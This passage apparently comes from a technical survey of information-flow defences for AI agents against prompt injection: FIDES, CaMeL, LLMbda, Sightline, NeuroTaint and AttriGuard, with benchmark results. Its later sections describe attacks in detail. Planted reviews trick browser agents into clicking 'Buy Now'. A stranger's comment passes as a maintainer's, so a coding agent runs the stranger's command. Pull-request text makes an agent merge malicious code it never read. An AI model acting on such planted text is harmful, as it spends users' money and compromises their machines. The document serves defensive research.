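Possible writers:        {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}
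Permitted readers:       {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
```

Under the first rule, a summary of ten messages is untrusted if any one of the messages is. The second join is a union because any of the four people could have influenced the result. The third join combines confidentiality labels, which list the people allowed to read something, and it is an intersection because only B and C were allowed to read both sources.

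Costa and colleagues pair an integrity label with a confidentiality label and join each label separately. For instance, joining a trusted secret with an untrusted public web page gives data that is untrusted and secret.

### How FIDES hides fields

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, labels every message, tool call, argument and result.

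They compare it with a simpler agent, here called the basic tracking planner, which keeps one label for the whole conversation. The system prompt and the user's request start as trusted, and the planner combines the conversation's label with that of everything it reads. The first email from a stranger therefore makes the conversation permanently untrusted, and the agent can no longer take any action that requires a trusted decision, even if every email was harmless.

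FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted fields out of the conversation:

1. The tool attaches a metadata label to any node of the record it returns. A node can be a single value, an object or an array, and the label covers everything beneath it.
2. FIDES compares the top node's label with the conversation's label. If adding the node would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the node in memory and puts a variable name in its place. If not, it repeats the comparison for each node inside.
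3. The planner reads the fields that remain, along with the variable names, and chooses its next tool call. The conversation keeps its old label.
4. If the planner uses a variable as an argument, FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and its label just before the call. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument.
5. If the planner needs to know something about a hidden value, it sends the variable and a question to a quarantined model, with a schema for the answer. Constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing any token that would break the schema, enforces the format. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the conversation's label and those of all the variables the question used.
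6. If that still isn't enough, the planner can reveal a variable's contents. The conversation then takes on the variable's label as well.

Step 2 hides a field only if the field would change the conversation's label. Once the planner has revealed an untrusted value, the conversation is labelled untrusted, so later untrusted fields can enter it in full. After that, protection depends on the checks before each tool call.

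Variable names can also expose text to the planner. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, a variable's name includes the key of the field it replaces. One variable name in their examples contains a hotel's name, because the tool used hotel names as keys. If strangers could choose the keys, their text would reach the planner. A developer could prevent this by labelling the whole object as untrusted, so that one variable hides both its keys and its values.

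### Adding the data type to the label

A label in FIDES can also include the value's type. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information each can carry, and the join of two types is the higher-ranked one.

When a policy accepts an untrusted yes/no answer for an important action, that is an endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted after a check. Here, the check is that software has limited the answer to one bit.

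Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner's next step depends on the emails, so it queries the quarantined model for whether they contain a request, reads the yes-or-no answer, and continues only if the answer is yes. It then requests the event's details, which are stored in a variable that it passes to the calendar tool without reading. An attacker's email can still cause an unwanted event with false details, but it can't make the planner forward the user's mail instead.

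### One request, with its labels

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the latest email and send the summary to Alice. The latest email is Dana's message about Thursday's meeting, with its four fields. The mail tool's developer has cautiously labelled only the identifier as trusted. The table shows the integrity labels at each step.

| Step | What happens | Labels on the data | Conversation |
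|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes the request | Request: T | T |
| 2 | The planner calls the mail tool and asks for one email | Call: T; number of emails: T | T |
| 3 | The mail tool returns the record | Identifier: T; sender, subject and body: U | T |
| 4 | FIDES replaces three fields with variables | Identifier: T, visible; SENDER-1, SUBJECT-1 and BODY-1: U, hidden | T |
| 5 | The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize BODY-1 | Call: T; question: T; BODY-1: U | T |
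| 6 | FIDES stores the answer as SUMMARY-1 | SUMMARY-1: T ⊔ U = U, hidden | T |
| 7 | The planner calls the message tool with Alice's name and SUMMARY-1 | Call: T; recipient: T; message: U | T |
| 8 | The call passes the policy check, and the tool sends the message | Confirmation: T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, hidden | T |

The check in step 8 compares each label with the most restrictive one that the policy accepts:

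```
call ⊑ T      recipient ⊑ T      message ⊑ U
```

Under the first two conditions, neither the decision to send a message nor the choice of recipient may depend on untrusted data. Any integrity label satisfies the third condition, so the message can contain a stranger's words. Here the recipient is trusted because the user specified Alice.

If Dana's email had told the agent to send the user's files to an outsider, the planner would never have read the instruction. The quarantined model would have, but it can't call tools. It could still write a false or empty summary, which Alice would receive. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the message to be trusted too, but that would block every summary of a stranger's email.

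The recipient rule also blocks some legitimate requests. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever Dana's email named, the recipient's label would have been U and the call would have failed. The basic tracking planner would have been blocked even in the original example, because its conversation would have become untrusted at step 3.

### Trusted actions and permitted readers

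The recipient rule is a variation on the trusted-action policy, the first of two general policies that Costa and colleagues describe. This policy allows a tool call with important consequences only if both the call and its arguments are trusted. A developer can relax this requirement for particular arguments, such as the text of a message.

The confidentiality policy allows an agent to send data only if every recipient already has permission to read it. If only Dana and the user may read Dana's email, then only they may read the summary, so the policy would stop the agent from sending it to Alice.

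A developer can require both policies or accept either one. Requiring both would stop the agent from sending Alice the summary, even though the user asked for it. Accepting either would let the agent send it, because the user made that decision and no stranger influenced it. If an untrusted email had influenced the decision, the agent could send data only to people permitted to read it. An attacker might still cause an unwanted message, but couldn't use it to expose data to anyone else.

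Confidentiality labels can also prevent leaks when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed Alex separately. After reading both emails, the agent drafts a reply to Marco. The draft's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

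Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels in this way can enforce a formal property called explicit secrecy. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the agent's tool calls. The property is:

```
if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)
```

The sign =ₗ means the public parts are the same. The same series of calls would leave the same public data whatever the secrets were.

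The property doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. Denning calls this an implicit flow. For example, if an agent messages Alice only when the user's account is overdrawn, receiving a message tells her that the account is overdrawn, whatever the message contains. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would stop an agent from taking almost any public action after reading secret data.

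### The AgentDojo results

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the benchmark's most effective fixed attack. With GPT-4o and suitable policies, they found that no attacks succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers rejected these after checking them by hand.

The FIDES paper gives several reasons for rejecting attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful against the tested planners. In some cases, the benchmark counted a tool call that the policy had blocked. In others, the attacker got the agent to do something the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. Some attacks only changed the agent's text, for example by adding praise for a hotel. FIDES isn't designed to prevent these last two outcomes, so the count of zero successful attacks doesn't mean that strangers had no influence.

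Hiding fields without checking policies did not stop every attack. With policy checks turned off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could reveal an untrusted value and then continue as usual. A stricter planner that could never look inside variables allowed no attacks, but it could complete tasks that required reading the text only by luck. In one banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift without seeing payment descriptions, and it guessed correctly because only one payment was dated January 1.

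The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. "Basic" is the basic tracking planner, and both it and FIDES ran with policy checks on.

| Suite | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, basic | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no defence | o1, basic | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
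| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average of suites | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic tracking planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. But compared with an agent with no defence, its rate was 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

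The basic tracking planner did better in Travel because the policies allow many travel tools to run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data was rarely necessary. GPT-4o also handled variables worse than o1, making mistakes such as confusing their names.

Other failures happened because the policy worked as intended. In more than 40% of the Banking and Slack tasks, the agent has to read data to decide what to do next. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the agent can't make a payment the file calls for. A better model won't fix this unless the policy marks some of what the agent reads as trusted. Constrained decoding might help with some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues left it out of the version they tested.

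They didn't test the recipient rule either. For tools such as payments, their policy checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted and ignored the labels of the arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the planner could have the quarantined model extract the payee's account number, then pass the number to the payment tool without reading it. The policy would allow this payment even if a stranger had supplied the account number. Requiring a trusted account number would stop the fraud, but it would also block legitimate bills from outside.

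Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so every field that the benchmark's attackers could write already had the right label. Their evaluation is therefore a fair test of the tracking, but it doesn't test whether developers can label fields correctly in a real service.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the payment descriptions but left the amounts and dates visible as trusted data. The planner decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. In a real bank, the sender chooses the payment amount, so an outsider could influence that decision through a field labelled trusted.

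FIDES also takes longer than an ordinary agent, because each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists running time as a limitation of defences that use variables in this way.

### Asking the user to endorse data

The planner in FIDES doesn't have access to the policies, so it may reveal a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia's planner has access to the labels and policies, and must explain why it needs to reveal a variable before it does so.

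Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents. If the user agrees, the label changes from U to T, and the planner can read the text without making the conversation untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each requiring an important tool call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. If the agent only needs to read the text and has no important calls left to make, it can skip the request and let the conversation become untrusted.

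A single approval is convenient, but the user has to read the whole email carefully. If an attacker has added an eleventh item, endorsing the email makes that item trusted too. Separate approvals would show the unwanted action by itself, though people who see too many requests may stop reading them.

Kolluri and colleagues measured what share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every important call completed 24.3%. Basic tracking raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and Prudentia to 59.1%. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed fewer approvals across all the tasks it completed (19.2 against 36.8). The researchers ran these tests without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request, so the figures don't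 show how well real people spot a bad request.

Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Posts and issue descriptions were labelled as untrusted, and buttons and other parts of the page as trusted. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. The tasks suited this approach because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and never needed to read the untrusted text.

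### Labels in products

Microsoft's announcement *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) introduces FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers label the data their tools return and specify which tools can't run in an untrusted conversation. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables. If a call violates the policy, the framework can either block it or ask the user to approve it.

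The announcement's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues. Its code puts the title, body and author's name into one piece of text and labels all of it as untrusted. This is safe, but it hides the author's name along with the title and body. An agent that must apply fixes only from maintainers would need GitHub's record of the author as a separate, trusted field. The framework allows this if the developer returns the fields as separate items.

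The announcement says the framework treats a tool's output as trusted if the developer forgets to label it, while Microsoft's documentation says the default is untrusted. Developers should check the default in the version they install, because if it is trusted, a forgotten label would let a stranger's text pass as trusted.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. The labels are stored in Model Context Protocol metadata, and the format can attach one to any node of a JSON record. But GitHub's server currently labels only the whole result. It marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted, so, like GitHub Next's scheme, it misses untrusted text that someone has pasted into a private repository. Microsoft describes finer-grained labels as future work.

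Coding agents also run shell commands, which are harder to check because a single command can start other programs and read many files. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, a November paper, track labels by watching what each command does. Their system gives the command this label:

```
command = conversation ⊔ arguments ⊔ files read ⊔ servers contacted
```

Flowsh holds back the command's changes to files until it has checked them against the policy, and it checks each network request before sending it. None of the attacks in its 19 test cases succeeded. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

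Kim and colleagues give each file and each server a single label. If an agent saves an email record to a file and then uses a command to extract the identifier, the identifier gets the same label as the body. All data from GitHub's server gets one label, whether GitHub generated it or a stranger typed it. This approach is cautious, but saving a record to a file discards any labels the mail tool had put on individual fields.

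## What happens to the labels once the model has read the text?

FIDES keeps untrusted text away from its planner for as long as it can, but many tasks require some model to read that text, and labels then become much less precise. When an ordinary program extracts the sender's address from an email record, its code shows which field the address came from. A language model computes each word of its answer from everything in its context, and nobody has an exact rule for determining which field shaped which word.

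The safe rule is still to give the answer the combined labels of everything the model read, including text irrelevant to the question, such as a stranger's comment. Costa and colleagues do this by default. The labels then build up, which security researchers call label creep, and soon block useful actions, as they did for the basic tracking planner on AgentDojo.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Suppose a user tells an agent, "If my latest email asks to move Thursday's meeting, update my calendar and let Alice know." The latest email is from Dana, who wants to start at ten, so the agent copies the new time into the calendar. This is an explicit flow because a value from the email ends up in a tool call.

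The agent also sends Alice the message "The meeting has moved." None of Dana's words are in it, but Alice would have received nothing if Dana had written about lunch. This is an implicit flow, because Dana's email changed which action the agent took.

Language models make both kinds of flow harder to follow. A model can summarize or translate a stranger's text, so an explicit flow may leave no matching words. And when a model decides what to do next, no line of code shows the condition. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) therefore defines an implicit flow as one where replacing the outside text with something neutral would change the tool call, even though none of the text's content appears in the call.

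### What does explicit secrecy guarantee?

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which guarantees only that the agent's calls don't copy a secret into a public place. If Dana's email is confidential, the message to Alice still satisfies explicit secrecy, even though Alice can infer something about the email from receiving the message.

Non-interference is a stronger property that covers both kinds of flow. It requires the public results to be the same whatever the secrets are, even when the secrets could affect the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive. Under it, an agent that had opened a private calendar couldn't post a public announcement, even if the user had dictated every word.

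Explicit secrecy is an established compromise. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, relies on it too. The guarantee also does not cover what an observer could learn from timing or the size of network packets.

Integrity is easier to protect. Once the planner has read untrusted text, the trusted-action policy blocks its important tool calls, even if none of that text appears in the arguments.

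### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in March 2025, has the planner make its decisions before any tool returns data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a design that works like this:

1. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a Python program that sets out the tool calls and the conditions for making them.
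2. An interpreter runs the program and stores tool output in variables that the planner never reads.
3. When the program needs information from free text, it asks a quarantined model.
4. Each value carries a record of its origins and permitted readers, called its capabilities. The interpreter works out the record for every new value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the tool's policy.

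For the request about Thursday's meeting, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
email = get_latest_email()
reply = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does this ask to move Thursday's meeting? If so, to what time?",
    email.body)

if reply.wants_to_move:
    update_event("Thursday's meeting", start=reply.new_time)
    send_message("Alice", "The meeting has moved.")
```

The condition is now in the code, where the interpreter can read it. Dana's email can still determine whether the program takes that branch, but it can't add a tool call to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

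The interpreter has two modes for deciding what a value depends on. Normal mode follows explicit flows, so a value depends only on the values used to compute it. Strict mode adds implicit flows, so everything inside a branch or loop also depends on the condition that controls it. The modes give different origins for the message to Alice:

| Argument | Origins in normal mode | Origins in strict mode |
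|---|---|---|
| New start time | Dana's email | Dana's email |
| Message to Alice | User's request | User's request and Dana's email |

*SPA*, which also checks a plan before running it, applies the strict rule to every step:

```
step = surrounding condition ⊔ value 1 ⊔ value 2 ⊔ ...
```

Here each name stands for that item's label. If a policy required messages to Alice to be trusted, normal mode would allow this one and strict mode would block it. Strict mode therefore catches more influence but also stops more legitimate work.

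Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest switching to strict mode automatically whenever a secret determines how many times a loop runs. Otherwise, someone who can count the agent's web requests could learn the secret. Tallam and Miller didn't test how many tasks the switch would block.

Even a system that tracks conditions can miss implicit flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give an example in which CaMeL correctly blocks an email because the decision to send it depends on a secret bank balance. But CaMeL can miss a leak through a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a secret condition is false. When the condition is true, the program skips that line, so the interpreter never updates the variable's label. The variable stays labeled public, although its unchanged value reveals that the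 condition was true.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that closes this gap. They proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language and checked the proof by computer. The theorem allows for the model's randomness but doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. Developers must write any endorsement explicitly into the program, where a reviewer can find it.

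Attacks on an agent built in LLMbda failed in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's utility. This suggests a form of non-interference can be practical for some agents, though the banking suite has only 16 user tasks. The theorem guarantees that labels follow the data, but a developer could still write a policy that permits a harmful call.

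### When one agent passes text to another

CaMeL's records can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one to query a database of job applicants, one to send notifications and one to coordinate them. The coordinator inserted a summary of the applicant data into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planner read text that an attacker had planted in the database. The agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

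Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label didn't travel with the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the receiving planner can't read the data.

On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The weakness is real, but these attacks rarely exploited it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models.

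### Keeping only the labels that mattered

CaMeL still gives a quarantined model's answer the labels of everything the model read. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to be more precise. Suppose an agent looks up New York's population and finds one trusted and one untrusted source. If the trusted source is enough to answer the question, the answer doesn't need the untrusted label.

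Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The system removes the less trusted documents and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the score falls only slightly, the model answers again using just the remaining documents.
4. The system returns the new answer with the label of those documents.

In symbols, the system accepts the smaller set of documents if:

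```
U(answer | all documents) − U(answer | remaining documents) ≤ λ
```

*U* is a score for how well the model predicts the original answer, and *λ* is the largest drop the developer will accept.

The comparison in step 2 is an estimate, and an attacker might be able to distort it. But the label on the final answer is guaranteed, because the model wrote that answer without seeing the removed documents. The untrusted documents can still affect whether the system returns the first or second answer, which is a small implicit flow.

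Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama-2 models. One test used invented personal records, with 14 differently labeled documents per question. The method found exactly the right combinations of documents for 86% of the questions. When the researchers asked the larger model which documents had mattered, it was right 13% of the time.

News articles were harder, and the smaller model found 57% of the cases in which a better label was possible, while the larger one found 39%. When the method improved an answer's label, it had wrongly left out a necessary source 23% of the time with the smaller model and 19% with the larger. This mistake can make the new answer worse, but its label remains correct.

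The method takes little computation when there are only two labels, because the system has just one smaller set to try. If labels are sets of possible writers, as in the richer scheme from Costa and colleagues, each additional document can double the number of combinations. Fourteen documents by different writers give 16,384 combinations, although the method can usually rule out many of them early.

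### Looking inside the model

Newer methods try to measure a piece of text's influence from the model's internal computation. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much small changes to the model's internal representation of the text would change the probabilities of its output. If the probabilities would barely change, the text counts as having little influence.

This can fail when the model is confident. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the signal contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the model's chosen output. If the model is 99.9% sure that the answer is "yes", the factor is 0.001, even if one email completely determined the answer. Small changes to that email don't affect the answer, even though replacing it with a different email would.

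Sightline instead measures attention, the mechanism most language models use to move information between parts of a text. Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can't affect the output unless attention carries it there. But models give at least a little attention to everything, and they also proved that an input can have an important influence even when it receives very little. They therefore trained Sightline on labelled examples to predict which inputs the output depended on.

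They tested Sightline on calls to language models from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects that weren't in the training data. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. But the rule that taints everything was already right for most inputs in these programs. Only 12–14% of inputs had no influence on the output, so Sightline removed roughly 5–9% of all labels.

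Sightline's 1% limit is a statistical guarantee that holds on average if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can deliberately write text that doesn't resemble them, so the limit doesn't cover every attack. In an encouraging test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attacker's tool call through.

### NeuroTaint checks the log afterwards

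NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues released in April 2026, reconstructs flows from an agent's log after the agent has finished. It builds a graph connecting outside sources, tool calls and stored memories. The graph keeps its labels between sessions, so NeuroTaint can connect a report written on Thursday to a web page that the agent saved to memory on Monday.

For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint first looks for explicit flows by checking for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for overlapping words and similar meaning. If it finds none, it looks for an implicit flow by prompting a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the source. The language model also outputs its confidence.

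The researchers built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from an outside source should reach or influence a sensitive call. With GPT-4.1 mini running the agent, NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed flows and false alarms into one number, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Most of the flows it missed involved text that the agent had repeatedly paraphrased or later retrieved from memory.

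The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. Cai and colleagues' version of it missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms. They describe FIDES as looking for a path between a source and a sensitive tool, and say it misses cases where a web page changes the agent's choice of tool. But in the original design, a planner that has read an untrusted page passes the untrusted label to its later calls. On InjecAgent, which scores unsafe actions, the two systems had almost identical results.

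With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended flows. Cai and colleagues say the rate dropped because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sensitive tool, so the figure doesn't show how many actual flows NeuroTaint missed.

NeuroTaint's findings are estimates that depend on similarity thresholds and a model's judgement. NeuroTaint also can't stop a payment the agent has already made, but it is useful for investigating an incident or finding routes that a developer's policies should cover.

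### AttriGuard repeats the decision

Knowing that a record influenced an action doesn't show that the action was wrong. In a survey of agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, note that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. AttriGuard, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, introduced in March 2026, tries to tell the difference before the agent acts:

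1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding. It turns structures such as JSON into ordinary sentences and changes "you should send the report" into a statement about what the text says.
3. The agent's model receives the rewritten text, along with the same user request and past actions, and chooses its next call again.
4. AttriGuard blocks the original call if the second attempt doesn't use the same tool. If only the arguments differ, another model decides whether the original call still fits the user's request.

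The agent still works from the original text, which keeps details that rewriting might lose. When GPT-4.1 mini worked only from the rewritten text, its utility fell from 71% to 62%.

On AgentDojo, none of four fixed types of attack succeeded against AttriGuard or CaMeL with either model in the table below. The table compares the two defenses' utility without an attack and their average running time during one type of attack.

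| Model | Measure | No defence | CaMeL | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Utility | 57.6% | 38.0% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Time per task | 11.5 s | 165.5 s | 32.4 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Utility | 59.8% | 37.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Time per task | 14.2 s | 105.4 s | 41.2 s |

He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard with an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked and had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Against PromptArmor, which had also stopped every fixed attack on the Gemini cases, it succeeded in 29.5% with Gemini and 41.0% with Llama.

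AttriGuard therefore estimates what caused a call, and He and colleagues say that it isn't provably robust. They also left out tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action, such as completing every item on a to-do list that a stranger can edit.

False facts are another likely weakness, because the rewriting is meant to preserve factual content. If a stranger's comment appears under a maintainer's name, the rewritten version may still attribute it to the maintainer, and the agent would probably make the same call with either version.

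## Does filtering only the untrusted fields leave exploitable gaps?

Even if a developer labels every field of an email and filters only the ones a stranger can write, an attacker can still influence the agent's decisions with false information. A label may be wrong, the model may misread where a field ends, or a correctly labelled value may be false.

| Gap | Example in an email | What could close it |
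|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The developer trusts the sender's display name, which the sender typed | Finding out who really writes the field |
| Misread boundary | The model takes part of the body for a message from someone else | Keeping the text away from the model, or having code read the fields |
| False value | The body gives a bank account that isn't the supplier's | Checking the account against another record |

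In all three examples, a parser reads the record correctly and the attacker doesn't need to include a command, so a filter that searches the body for commands can work as intended and still miss the attack.

### When a field seems to end early

Choi and colleagues studied the misread boundary in July 2026. In one of their examples, an attacker emails the user, and the mail tool returns an accurate record with the attacker's address in the sender field. A parser would find one email from one sender, but text in the body leads the model to treat the body as finished and the rest as a second email from Alice. If the user asks what Alice wrote, the agent repeats the attacker's words.

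Escaping protects a parser from this kind of attack, because the attacker needs the exact character that ends a value. The program that writes the record only has to mark a few characters as ordinary text, and the parser will always treat them that way.

A language model has no fixed rule for where a value ends, so a correctly escaped value can still look as if it has ended early. Choi and colleagues call their technique "probabilistic delimiter injection". A delimiter is whatever separates one piece of data from the next. With GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded in 41.8% of JSON cases even though the planted text was properly escaped. When the researchers used substitute delimiters that a JSON parser would never accept as structure, the success rate was between 35.8% and 43.3%.

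Escaping is still necessary because ordinary programs read the record too. But it doesn't protect the model, and escaping more characters wouldn't fix that, since nobody can list every mark a model might take for a boundary.

The boundary may be between two fields, two records or the results of two tool calls. A model that misidentifies where one tool's result ends can be wrong about what the agent has already done.

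### What happened in web and coding agents

A web agent usually reads a summary of a page instead of its source code. The summary gives each button, link and piece of text an identifier, and the agent keeps a private map from the identifiers to the real elements. To press a button, the model outputs that button's identifier.

Choi and colleagues found that anyone able to post a product review could exploit this arrangement. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, a planted review led the model to confuse the "Buy Now" button's identifier with that of a harmless button. The agent clicked "Buy Now" and bought the product. The attacker hadn't changed the real button or the agent's map. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that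 an attacker can't easily predict.

The researchers also attacked the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The agents generally refused commands that plainly came from an unknown user. In one attack, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had suggested in a GitHub discussion. The agent mistook text in a stranger's comment for a separate comment by a maintainer and ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine, even though GitHub's own author field was correct throughout.

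In another attack, the developer asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code looked good. Text in the request's description led the model to act as if it had already reviewed the code and found it harmless. The agent then merged malicious code it had never read. A list of GitHub's trusted fields wouldn't have covered this case, because the attacker had forged part of the agent's own history.

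Email and chat assistants made similar mistakes. ChatGPT and Claude each named the wrong person as the sender of an email. Claude Code, connected to Slack, attributed a sensitive message to a channel's administrator when an ordinary member had written it.

Asking the user for approval did little to prevent these attacks. The coding agents ask by default before running a command, but they base the explanation they show on the same misreading. The confirmation message for the planted fix attributed it to the maintainer. Choi and colleagues describe a message from Claude in Chrome that named the website but not the button. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, instead describes a plan that the user approves before the agent has read the page, so the plan lists only harmless steps. In both accounts, the user has no reason to object.

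A better confirmation message would take its facts from the parsed record. If ordinary code displayed the comment's real author next to the command, the user could see that the maintainer hadn't written the comment.

### Vendors' responses and newer models

According to FPT IS, the researchers reported the problem to the vendors in January 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged it, but Nanobrowser's developers didn't reply. FPT IS also says Choi told The Hacker News in July that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind by then.

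The team repeated the shopping attack that month with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and it still worked. Choi writes in *Agent Data Injection* that any website with user-written content could carry the attack. Opus 4.8 recognized the planted review and refused to click anything further, but only after it had placed the order. Spotting an attack after reading the result of an action is too late if the action can't be undone.

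These repeat tests cover one attack on one product. They show that the weakness remained after a change of model, but they give no success rate, so they don't show whether the attack succeeded less often. They also don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, whose published safety results mainly concern planted instructions.

### Testing one record at a time

Choi and colleagues measured the misreading separately from an agent's other behavior by giving models a single tool response and asking a question about it. They based the test on one by Kate and colleagues, who had measured how well models read tool output when there was no attack.

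Of the benchmark's 157 cases, 112 use JSON records of calendar events, shared files, emails, GitHub issues and comments, and reviews of academic papers. The other 45 use summaries of web pages. Most of the JSON came from real services, with personal details removed, but the researchers wrote the paper reviews and web pages. Some questions are about one value, such as who wrote the first comment, and others are about the whole response, such as how many events a calendar contains. An attack succeeds if the model's answer contains the attacker's data.

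The next table shows results for six models from the second half of 2025. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when there is no attack.

| Model | JSON accuracy | JSON attack success | Web page accuracy | Web page attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% | 40.3% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
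| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% | 97.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% | 97.8% | 93.3% |

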